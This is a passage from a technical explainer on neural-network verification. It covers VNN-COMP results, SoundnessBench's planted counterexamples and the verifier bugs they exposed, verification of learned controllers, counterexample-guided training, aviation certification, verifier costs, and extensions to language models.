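Of the 1,416 instances left after PGD, α,β-CROWN proved 91% and disproved 1.3%. SuperSimple's simple bounds had already proved 468 of these instances. α,β-CROWN's more elaborate methods therefore added about 815 proofs but at most 19 violations, and nine of those violations probably came from its stronger attack.

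The 91% figure may not hold in general for properties that survive PGD. The proposers of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet removed images that were easy to prove robust, which lowers the share of proofs. The open instances are also the hardest, so they may contain a higher share of violations than the settled ones.

On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN found all 33 violations in 1.0 to 1.2 seconds, while its fastest proof took 2.4 seconds. SuperSimple found the same 33. Neither the attacks nor the branching found a violation of the 40 open properties within 100 seconds, though some of these properties may still be false.

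### SobolBox: a search without the network's gradients

SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, treats the network as a black box, choosing inputs and using only the network's outputs. It begins with a Sobol sequence, a list of points that covers a box more evenly than random points do. If none of these is a violation, SobolBox tries to improve the points with the most extreme outputs. It uses a particle swarm, in which many candidates move towards the best points found so far, and then a local optimiser.

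On ACAS Xu, SobolBox found 42 of the 47 violations. These were the 38 that SuperSimple's PGD attack found and four of the nine it missed. SobolBox also found three of the six violations in ml4acopf, where SuperSimple found none. Evenly spread samples may land on a violation that a gradient can lead away from.

On safeNLP, by contrast, SobolBox found 203 of the 662 violations and PGD found all of them. Dividing each input's range into four parts gives 1,024 cells for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network but about $10^{18}$ for the 30 inputs of a safeNLP network, far too many to sample. PGD instead moves all 30 inputs in a useful direction at each step.

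The time limit probably contributed too. SobolBox usually took more than a minute to finish optimising on ACAS Xu instances where it found no violation, but safeNLP allows only 20 seconds per instance. The 203 violations are therefore probably close to what SobolBox can find from its initial samples alone.

How well sampling works depends on the number of inputs that vary rather than the network's total. SobolBox found all eight violations on the distribution-shift benchmark, whose network has 792 inputs. Of these, 784 appear to be the pixels of a fixed image, which would leave eight that vary. It also found all 17 violations on the Collins aircraft-maintenance benchmark, where the robustness properties vary at most 16 of several hundred inputs.

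### Benchmarks without a SuperSimple result

α,β-CROWN found 95 of its violations on the eight benchmarks where SuperSimple has no results. These missing results are poor evidence about PGD. On the Collins benchmark, for example, n2v found most of the 17 violations in about 0.1 seconds each, so SuperSimple's results are more likely missing because of a technical problem than because the attack failed.

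PGD gets stuck on binarised networks, such as the traffic-sign networks, unless it uses a substitute gradient. α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of the 45 traffic-sign instances, Vibecheck in 22 and PyRAT in 1. No other tool has a result.

No tool proved any of the 45 properties either, so the verifiers were useful on this benchmark only for finding violations. Those violations may not have come from an exact search, since a gradient attack with a substitute gradient also succeeded on some images in Khalil and colleagues' experiments, and teams can adapt their attacks to each benchmark. The difference between 36 and 22 shows that the method matters a great deal here, but a fair test of PGD would have to use a suitable substitute gradient.

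### How SoundnessBench hides violations from PGD

Nobody can refute a false proof without a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark, and no tool found a violation, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built *SoundnessBench* from networks trained to contain known counterexamples that are hard for attacks to find.

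They begin with random inputs that have 10 to 75 coordinates and one of two labels. For each network, they choose ten of these inputs and plant a counterexample $x'$ near each one. They change every coordinate by 98% to 100% of the allowed radius $\varepsilon$, which puts $x'$ close to a corner of the region. The network must misclassify $x'$ but classify the other points in the region correctly.

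The training loss has a part for each requirement. In terms of the margin, the first part is

$$\max(0,\ m(x') + 0.01).$$

This loss falls to zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01, so it does not push the lead any higher. The usual training loss would keep increasing the lead, which would make the counterexample easier for an attack to find.

The second part is adversarial training on violations that PGD finds. Training on only the newest violation often brings back old ones, because the network also has to keep the planted point misclassified. Zhou and colleagues therefore train on the perturbations from the last 300 rounds at once. Both techniques were essential in tests on one type of network. With both in place, an average of between 5.8 and 10 out of 10 counterexamples stayed hidden. Using the usual loss for the first part reduced that average to at most 1.2, and keeping only the last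 ten perturbations, or just the newest one, reduced it to zero.

A counterexample counted as hidden only if AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each (5 million gradient steps in total) also failed to find it. Zhou and colleagues obtained 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In two networks they examined more closely, moving a counterexample by an average of 0.05% of the radius in one and 0.4% in the other was enough to restore the correct label. They also added 260 instances without planted counterexamples so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

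### The verifier bugs it exposed

The hidden counterexamples exposed false proofs by three verifiers. One network used average pooling, which replaces each small patch of numbers with its average. On this network, α,β-CROWN wrongly verified all nine false properties when it split on ReLUs and six when it split on inputs. NeuralSAT made the same kind of error. Both verifiers use the auto_LiRPA library, which gave wrong bounds when neighbouring patches overlapped because it assumed they never did. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

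The 2023 version of Marabou falsely proved 19 of 20 properties of two vision transformers and all ten properties of a network with a different activation function. Its developers suspected a problem in how it used Gurobi, but the exact cause remained unknown.

The benchmark can miss less serious errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. On the four networks they tested, false proofs appeared only when they shrank the input region and the intermediate bounds by at least 26%, or randomly discarded at least 38% of new branches. A verifier with a smaller bug could therefore pass the benchmark and still produce false proofs elsewhere. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* also tests verifiers, using instances built so that their correct answers are known. It uncovered tolerance problems and an implementation bug in popular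 verifiers.

The hidden counterexamples were hard for the verifiers to find too. With 100 seconds per instance, the tested versions of α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and Marabou found none on many network types. α,β-CROWN did best on networks with sigmoid activations, finding 65% when it split on inputs.

Whether a counterexample counts as hidden also depends on the attack. On one network, α,β-CROWN found between 56% and 67% of the counterexamples, depending on its random seed. Zhou and colleagues attribute this variation to the random starting points of its PGD attack, even though a much longer PGD attack had missed these counterexamples.

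### Who found the hidden violations in 2026?

The competition's 2026 version has two new networks and 60 instances, with these results:

| Tool | Proved | Violations found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple's version of PGD found no violations, as the designers intended. n2v's result suggests that an attack can still find some of them. n2v found 14 violations but proved none of the true properties, so its exact analysis probably didn't get far on these networks, and the violations more likely came from its initial PGD search.

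α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found about three times as many. Both use branch and bound on a GPU, and smaller regions can make a hidden violation easier to reach, either for an attack or for a solver. α,β-CROWN could also have used BaB-Attack, which is part of its code. But the published descriptions of the two tools don't say which method they used on SoundnessBench, and a specially tuned attack could also explain part of their success.

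Tuning is a particular concern with α,β-CROWN because its team proposed the benchmark and knows how the violations are hidden. Each team chooses its own tool's settings, and Ladner and colleagues list reducing such tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

Vibecheck's 39 violations are better evidence that a general verifier can find what plain PGD misses, because its team at Stony Brook University did not propose SoundnessBench. The team built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The verifier combines several kinds of bounds with mixed-integer programming and a new branch-and-bound solver, and it received no penalties on this benchmark. However, the networks in SoundnessBench were trained specifically to defeat PGD, so we can't infer from this result how often ordinary networks contain such violations.

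## What the counterexamples are used for, and what limits their use

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) says a developer can take a counterexample as a sign that the network needs more training, add it to the training data, or write a rule that overrides the network in similar situations. In aviation, a counterexample can also count as evidence when a company seeks approval for a network. Each use requires a verifier that finishes in time and a violation that could happen in practice.

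### Faults in learned controllers

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error. The network observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward. Researchers have trained such controllers to choose the resolution of streamed video, set how fast a computer sends data over the internet, and schedule jobs in a data centre. They often train internet controllers in an emulator, so a controller may later encounter conditions that were absent from training.

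Each action affects the next state, so a fault may only show after several steps. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, therefore search for a bad sequence of states instead of a single bad input. Their tool, Verily, asks Marabou whether there are states $x_1, \dots, x_k$ such that

$$I(x_1), \qquad x_{i+1} \in E(x_i) \text{ for every } i < k, \qquad B(x_i) \text{ for at least one } i.$$

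Here $I$ marks the possible starting states, $B$ marks the bad states, and $E(x)$ contains every state that can follow $x$ once the network has acted. A "sat" answer comes with a complete scenario that leads from a starting state to a bad one. In video streaming, a bad state could be one where the network switches to low resolution even though all recent pieces of the video arrived quickly in high resolution.

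Other rules require something good to happen eventually, for example that the scheduler runs every job. A counterexample to such a rule is a sequence that returns to an earlier state without reaching a good one, because the system could then repeat the loop forever.

The query contains one copy of the network for each step. With $n$ ReLUs and $k$ steps, the number of combinations of ReLU states rises from $2^n$ to $2^{kn}$. Kazak and colleagues suggest starting with a small $k$ and raising it as time permits. They found that two steps were often enough to reveal a violation. If the search finds no violation, a longer sequence may still contain one.

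Some rules concern only one decision. Kazak and colleagues wrote four such rules for DeepRM, a network that schedules jobs on a cluster with 10 units of processor capacity and 10 of memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step, and a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 steps.

| State of the cluster | Jobs waiting | Required decision |
|---|---|---|
| half of each resource in use | five small | start one of them |
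| idle | one large | start it |
| fully in use | five small | wait |
| fully in use | five large | wait |

Kazak and colleagues used the verification tool Verily to check DeepRM, the video streamer Pensieve and the internet congestion controller Custard. It found counterexamples to several of the rules they checked, most of them simple scenarios. They warn against reading too much into these failures, because some of the systems contain checks that override the network when it picks a bad action, and longer training or more data might remove the fault. Verily tests only the network, so a counterexample shows where such a check is needed but doesn't show that the whole system fails.

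Eliyahu and colleagues developed the approach further in a tool called whiRL. It proved some natural requirements for three systems of the same kinds and found scenarios that violate others. Some requirements limit how long bad behaviour may last. For example, an internet controller must not keep its sending rate too low for too long when network conditions are excellent.

whiRL also exploits the fact that many of these controllers see a sliding window of recent observations. Suppose a state holds the last ten observations, each made up of three numbers. Five successive states then contain 150 numbers, but neighbouring states share nine of their ten observations, so only 42 of the numbers can vary independently. Building this overlap into the query makes the search much smaller.

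Controllers like these suit verifiers better than image classifiers do. Experts choose a few meaningful inputs for them, such as delay and packet loss, so a small network is often enough. An engineer can also judge whether a counterexample made of such inputs describes a plausible situation, which is much harder with thousands of slightly altered pixels.

### Choosing among trained networks

Counterexamples can also help in choosing among trained networks. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, use a verifier to identify networks that are likely to work well on inputs unlike their training data. They train several networks separately for the same task and measure how strongly the networks disagree. They reason that networks that have learned the right rule should agree on new inputs, while the others tend to make different mistakes.

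To compare two networks, the verifier searches a region for an input on which their outputs differ by more than a given amount. Finding one gives a lower bound on the largest disagreement, and proving that none exists gives an upper bound. Repeating the search with different amounts narrows the range between the bounds, much as Katz and colleagues did for the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The method then discards the networks that disagree most with the rest. Sampling or a gradient attack could also find disagreements, but neither could prove that two networks agree to within a given amount everywhere in the region.

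A verifier can search for inputs on which networks disagree, so nobody has to write down the correct output for each new input. But it won't detect a mistake that the networks share, which may happen when they were trained on the same data.

### Turning counterexamples into training data

Researchers have used counterexamples most systematically to train stable controllers. A controller is stable if it brings a system back to a target state, such as hovering in place for a drone. Engineers prove stability with a Lyapunov function $V$, which assigns 0 to the target and a positive number to every other state. If every step lowers $V$, the system approaches the target.

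In this work, one network acts as the controller and another usually represents $V$. If $x'$ is the state that follows $x$, the margin is

$$m(x) = V(x) - V(x'),$$

and a counterexample is a state, other than the target, where the margin is zero or negative. The training loop has four steps.

1. Train both networks on a sample of states.
2. Search the region for a state where $V$ fails to fall.
3. Add this state to the training data and train again, with a loss that penalises a low margin.
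4. Repeat the search and the training until the search finds nothing.

A system with a single number as its state shows how this works. Suppose the state grows by half at every step unless the controller acts, so $x' = 1.5x + u$. The controller is

$$u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

with $v = 0.4$, and the Lyapunov function is $V(x) = |x|$. If $x$ is positive, the next state is $0.5x$ and $V$ halves. If $x$ is negative, the next state is $1.1x$ and $V$ grows by 10%. A search for the lowest margin on $[-1, 1]$ returns $x = -1$, where the margin is $-0.1$. Training on this state raises $v$. Once $v$ reaches 0.7, the state after $-1$ is $-0.8$ and the margin is 0.2. The controller now shrinks every negative state by 20%, so the next search finds no violation and the loop ends.

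The search has to leave out the target, because the margin is always 0 there. The system also has to stay inside the region that the search covers, so researchers look for a limit $c$ such that the set of states with $V(x) < c$ lies within that region. Since $V$ only falls, a system that starts in this set can't leave it.

Early versions of the loop used SMT solvers or mixed-integer programs for the search. With either method, a search that finds no counterexample proves stability, so the last search is also the final check. But the loop may need many searches, and each one can be slow.

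In 2024, Lujie Yang, Hongkai Dai and their co-authors used gradient attacks, which take little compute, to search for counterexamples during training, and ran α,β-CROWN only afterwards to prove that the finished controller was stable. This division makes sense because missing a violation during training does little harm. The attack may find it in a later round, and if it doesn't, the verifier can still catch it at the end. The division also fits the results of the 2026 competition, where a plain attack found most of the known violations and verifiers contributed mainly proofs.

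CT-BaB, a training method from 2024, relies less on individual counterexamples. It divides the region into boxes, computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin in each one, and trains the networks to raise those bounds. It splits the hardest boxes as training proceeds. Each bound covers every state in its box, rather than the single state that a counterexample corrects, and training on the bounds also makes the later proof easier.

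Ladner and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team used CT-BaB to train the drone controller in LSNC-ReLU, one of the competition's benchmarks. The benchmark's network has only 275 parameters and six inputs. Each of its 80 properties covers a ring of states with $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$, and α,β-CROWN found violations of 12 of them. The team replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network so that the whole problem contains only ReLU functions. The proofs and violations therefore apply to an approximation of the drone, and a developer would have to replay a violation with the original equations to confirm it. The team writes in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that its Clip-and-Verify method can reduce the running time of such stability proofs by more than half.

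Cersyve applies a similar loop to safety. It trains a certificate, a network that marks a set of states as safe. The set must contain no forbidden state, and the controlled system must never leave it. The full toolkit combines ordinary pre-training, adversarial training and training guided by a verifier. Its benchmark covers control tasks with two to six state variables and networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The verifier has to check the entire state space rather than small regions around known examples, which is feasible only because the tasks have so few variables.

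Some methods use counterexamples to refine the controller's representation of its environment. They group similar states into coarse cells, train a controller that treats all states in a cell alike, and verify it. If verification fails, they use the counterexample to divide the cells more finely and train again.

### Does the loop end?

The same loop can repair a network after training. The developer finds a counterexample, adjusts the weights until the network handles it correctly, and searches for the next one. The repair should leave the network's other behaviour intact, but may not. Correcting only the newest violation can bring back old ones, as in the training of the SoundnessBench networks, so the developer has to train on earlier counterexamples too.

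The loop can go on forever even if no old violation returns. For example, a network might have the margin $m(x) = x - b$ on the region $[0, 1]$, where $b$ is a weight that starts at 0.5. The property fails wherever the margin is 0 or less, which is every $x$ from 0 to $b$. If the verifier returns $x = 0.5$, where the margin is 0, and the repair halves $b$ to 0.25, the old counterexample now has a positive margin, but $x = 0.25$ is a new one. If the verifier always returns the point where the margin is 0 and the repair always halves $b$, then $b$ stays above 0 and the property never holds.

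Either of two changes fixes this. The verifier can return the worst input, $x = 0$, in which case the repair has to make $b$ negative and the loop ends after one round. Or the repair can require a margin of at least 0.01 at each counterexample, in which case it lowers $b$ by 0.01 each time and the loop ends after 51 rounds.

The second change works more generally. Suppose each round of training gives every stored counterexample a margin of at least $\delta$, and moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the margin by more than $Ld$. Then all points closer than $\delta / L$ to a stored counterexample are safe. The next counterexample must therefore be at least that far from all earlier ones, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many such points.

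That number can still be very large. With $\delta / L = 0.01$ and inputs between $-1$ and 1, one input allows up to 201 counterexamples. Six inputs allow up to $201^6$, or about $6.6 \times 10^{13}$, if we measure distance by the input that changes most. In practice a repair usually corrects a much larger area, as in the controller example, where repairing one counterexample fixed all negative states. The argument also holds only if training reaches the required margin at every stored point. Training may fail to do so if the network is too small or the property conflicts with the task the network has to learn.

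### Aviation

Aircraft makers need certification authorities to approve any function that affects safety, and they must show, among other things, that the function does nothing unintended. In April 2023 Collins Aerospace and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a technical report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), on applying formal methods to systems that contain trained networks. Collins cites the report in its description of the maintenance benchmark at VNN-COMP, and calls checks of correctness and robustness a crucial step towards approval.

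An airline could use the networks' estimates of a part's remaining life to replace the part when its condition requires it instead of at fixed intervals, and pilots could see the estimates during flight. The three networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs.

The benchmark has rules about the direction in which a component's estimated life may move when certain readings shift by 5% to 20%. If a component shows more wear, for example, its estimated life should not get longer. A counterexample gives engineers the exact readings at which the network breaks this rule, and they can compare these with records from real components. A test on recorded flights might never include such readings.

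Approval depends more on proofs than on counterexamples. A counterexample gives a reason to retrain the network or restrict its use, but correcting the network's output on that one input leaves the rest of the input region unchecked. The applicant still needs a proof for the corrected network, so the verifier has to run again after every repair.

### The cost of running a verifier

In Kaulen's tests of robustly trained image classifiers, 2,994 of 60,000 verification tasks reached the 1,000-second limit without producing an answer, and together they used almost 35 days of computing time. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, Kaulen calls complete verification a major bottleneck for research on robust training, because a more robust network has limited practical value if nobody can prove its robustness in a reasonable time.

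The timeouts can even make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. For small changes to colour images, α,β-CROWN proved the standard network robust on 66.0% of the test images and the wider one on 60.3%, but it timed out on 6.6% and 14.3% respectively. The true figures therefore lie between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, so either could be more robust.

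When a verifier runs in every round of a training loop, the search time adds up. At 100 seconds per search, 1,000 rounds would take more than a day, not counting the training itself. A search that times out also produces no new training example. These are further reasons to use attacks during training and save the verifier for the end.

### The cost of building one

Writing a verifier now takes much less work than it used to. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck came second in both the regular and extended tracks of VNN-COMP 2026. In the regular track, it scored 2,278.6 points, 97% of α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0, and settled 3,108 instances, while α,β-CROWN settled 3,164.

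The same group at Stony Brook University maintains an older verifier, nnenum, which finished eleventh with 489.3 points. The comparison exaggerates the difference because nnenum runs without a GPU, has results on only 13 benchmarks and lost many points to penalties. Still, in two months, an AI coding tool and two people produced a verifier that nearly matched one that its team has refined for years.

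Wehbe and Bak used published techniques in Vibecheck, such as α-CROWN-style bounds, and they could test each version on the competition's public benchmarks. Bak is also an experienced verification researcher and a co-author of the competition's reports. The result therefore suggests that an expert can now quickly turn known methods into a competitive tool, but it is weaker evidence about what a newcomer could do.

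Vibecheck was written largely by AI, so its code may contain bugs. Bugs hardly matter for its 1,161 reported violations, because the organisers ran the network on each returned input. Its 1,947 proofs, however, depend on the code being correct. Vibecheck received no penalties in the regular track, which is some evidence that the proofs are right but doesn't establish that every one is. Quickly written code is therefore much less risky for someone who only wants counterexamples than for someone who needs proofs.

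### The size of the networks

The networks in the competition are small by the standards of modern AI. The two vision transformers have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team limited one to two layers and the other to three, gave each three attention heads, and replaced layer normalisation, a standard operation, with one easier to verify. Both transformers classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

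The same team also simplified the networks in two other benchmarks, one of which it proposed with researchers at Northeastern University. The object-detection benchmark keeps the output format of the YOLOv2 detector but replaces most of the network with a much smaller one. Real learned database indexes consist of several networks, one of which selects the next, but the database-index benchmark uses a single larger network because verifiers couldn't handle the selection step. A counterexample for a simplified network may not work on the system it was based on.

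A network's parameter count alone is a poor measure of how difficult it is to verify. The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, with 138 million parameters. Its 18 instances vary widely in difficulty because some allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. When few inputs can vary, most ReLUs keep the same state throughout the allowed input region, so the problem is much smaller than the network's size suggests. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN settled all six instances of a Collins Aerospace benchmark whose network has 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs.

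Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard programs for computing CROWN bounds must hold a network's weights and relaxation coefficients on a single accelerator. They adapt two techniques from training large models to the software behind α,β-CROWN. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within a layer between several accelerators. Fully sharded data parallelism stores part of the weights on each accelerator and gathers them when a calculation needs them.

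This makes it possible to compute bounds for networks that don't fit on one accelerator. It doesn't tighten the bounds, so a complete verifier would still have to split the problem.

### Language models

By 2021, researchers had verified small transformers that classify text. Three projects from 2026 extend verification methods to models that generate text, such as GPT-2, but only some of them return counterexamples.

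*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the verifier CORA on parts of language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by how its internal parts work, and a verifier can test whether such an explanation holds for every input in a region. Each run ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. According to the paper, verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. A run that finds no counterexample is therefore not always a proof.

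*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers whole models, including BERT-tiny, a two-layer sentence classifier with 4.4 million parameters, and the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For GPT-2, the method tries to certify that the predicted next token (roughly, the next word) stays the same when the input changes slightly. Calculating how the scores of all 50,257 possible tokens depend on the input would take too much computation, so the method does the detailed calculation for only a limited number of candidates.

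This method produces certificates, not counterexamples. To check the BERT-tiny certificates, the researchers separately searched for violations, using 2,000 random samples and short PGD attacks for each sentence. Part of the bound comes from samples, so a certificate is weaker evidence than a proof that covers every point. The GPT-2 test used 50 text samples at each perturbation size.

In the report by Ladner and colleagues, the NeuralSAT team lists a third project, ZonoGPT, among its 2026 publications. ZonoGPT is an abstract domain for large GPT models, a way to enclose all the values a network can produce. An enclosure alone can prove a property but can't confirm a violation, so a verifier would have to combine it with an attack or an exact search to return a counterexample.

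A counterexample for a language model must also be translated back into text. These methods vary the numbers that represent the words, and most combinations of those numbers don't correspond to any sentence. As with safeNLP, a violation may show a weakness in the network that no user could trigger by typing.

### Could the violation happen in use?

Robustness properties usually allow every pixel to change independently by a small amount. A real camera almost never produces the pattern of changes in a counterexample, because random noise would have to push thousands of pixels in the right directions. The counterexample matters more if an attacker can edit the image directly, because the attacker can submit it as the input.

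The property requires the same label throughout the region, but when larger perturbations are allowed, an expert might also assign a different label to some of the altered images. The verifier would then report a violation where the network made a reasonable decision. Checking every counterexample by hand takes too long, and replacing the expert with a group of other classifiers introduces their errors.

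One reply to these objections is to search only through changes that can plausibly occur. The Marabou team's distribution-shift benchmark connects a digit classifier to a second network that generates slanted versions of a given digit. A handwriting classifier will certainly be given slanted digits in use, unlike arbitrary patterns of pixel changes. The verifier varies the few numbers that control the slant, and the classifier has to recognise every resulting image. Tools found violations in 8 of the 72 instances.

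The aircraft-taxiing benchmark applies the same idea to a controller. Its network combines an image generator with the controller and takes four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Each violation therefore corresponds to a specific position and heading. The benchmark requires the controller's output to stay close to that of a simpler linear model. A violation shows that the linear model is inaccurate for that input, but the aircraft may still steer safely.

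These counterexamples are only as realistic as the images the generator produces. If no camera would record an image, the controller's response to it doesn't matter. In another benchmark, a generator produces an image of a vehicle at a specified distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. When the two distances differ, the generator may have put the vehicle at the wrong distance or the second network may have estimated it wrongly, and the counterexample alone doesn't show which.

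MetaRoom uses detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms, rather than a learned generator, to calculate what a robot's camera sees as it moves or turns, and the network has to keep recognising the same object. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

To fit the competition's file format, the proposers recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement and let every pixel vary independently within its range. The resulting box has 5,376 dimensions, although the real images depend on a single number, the camera's position or angle. A proof for the box covers every real image along the movement, but a counterexample may combine pixel values that never occur together. To find out whether any real image causes a violation, a developer would need to calculate the images along the actual movement and run the network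 on them.
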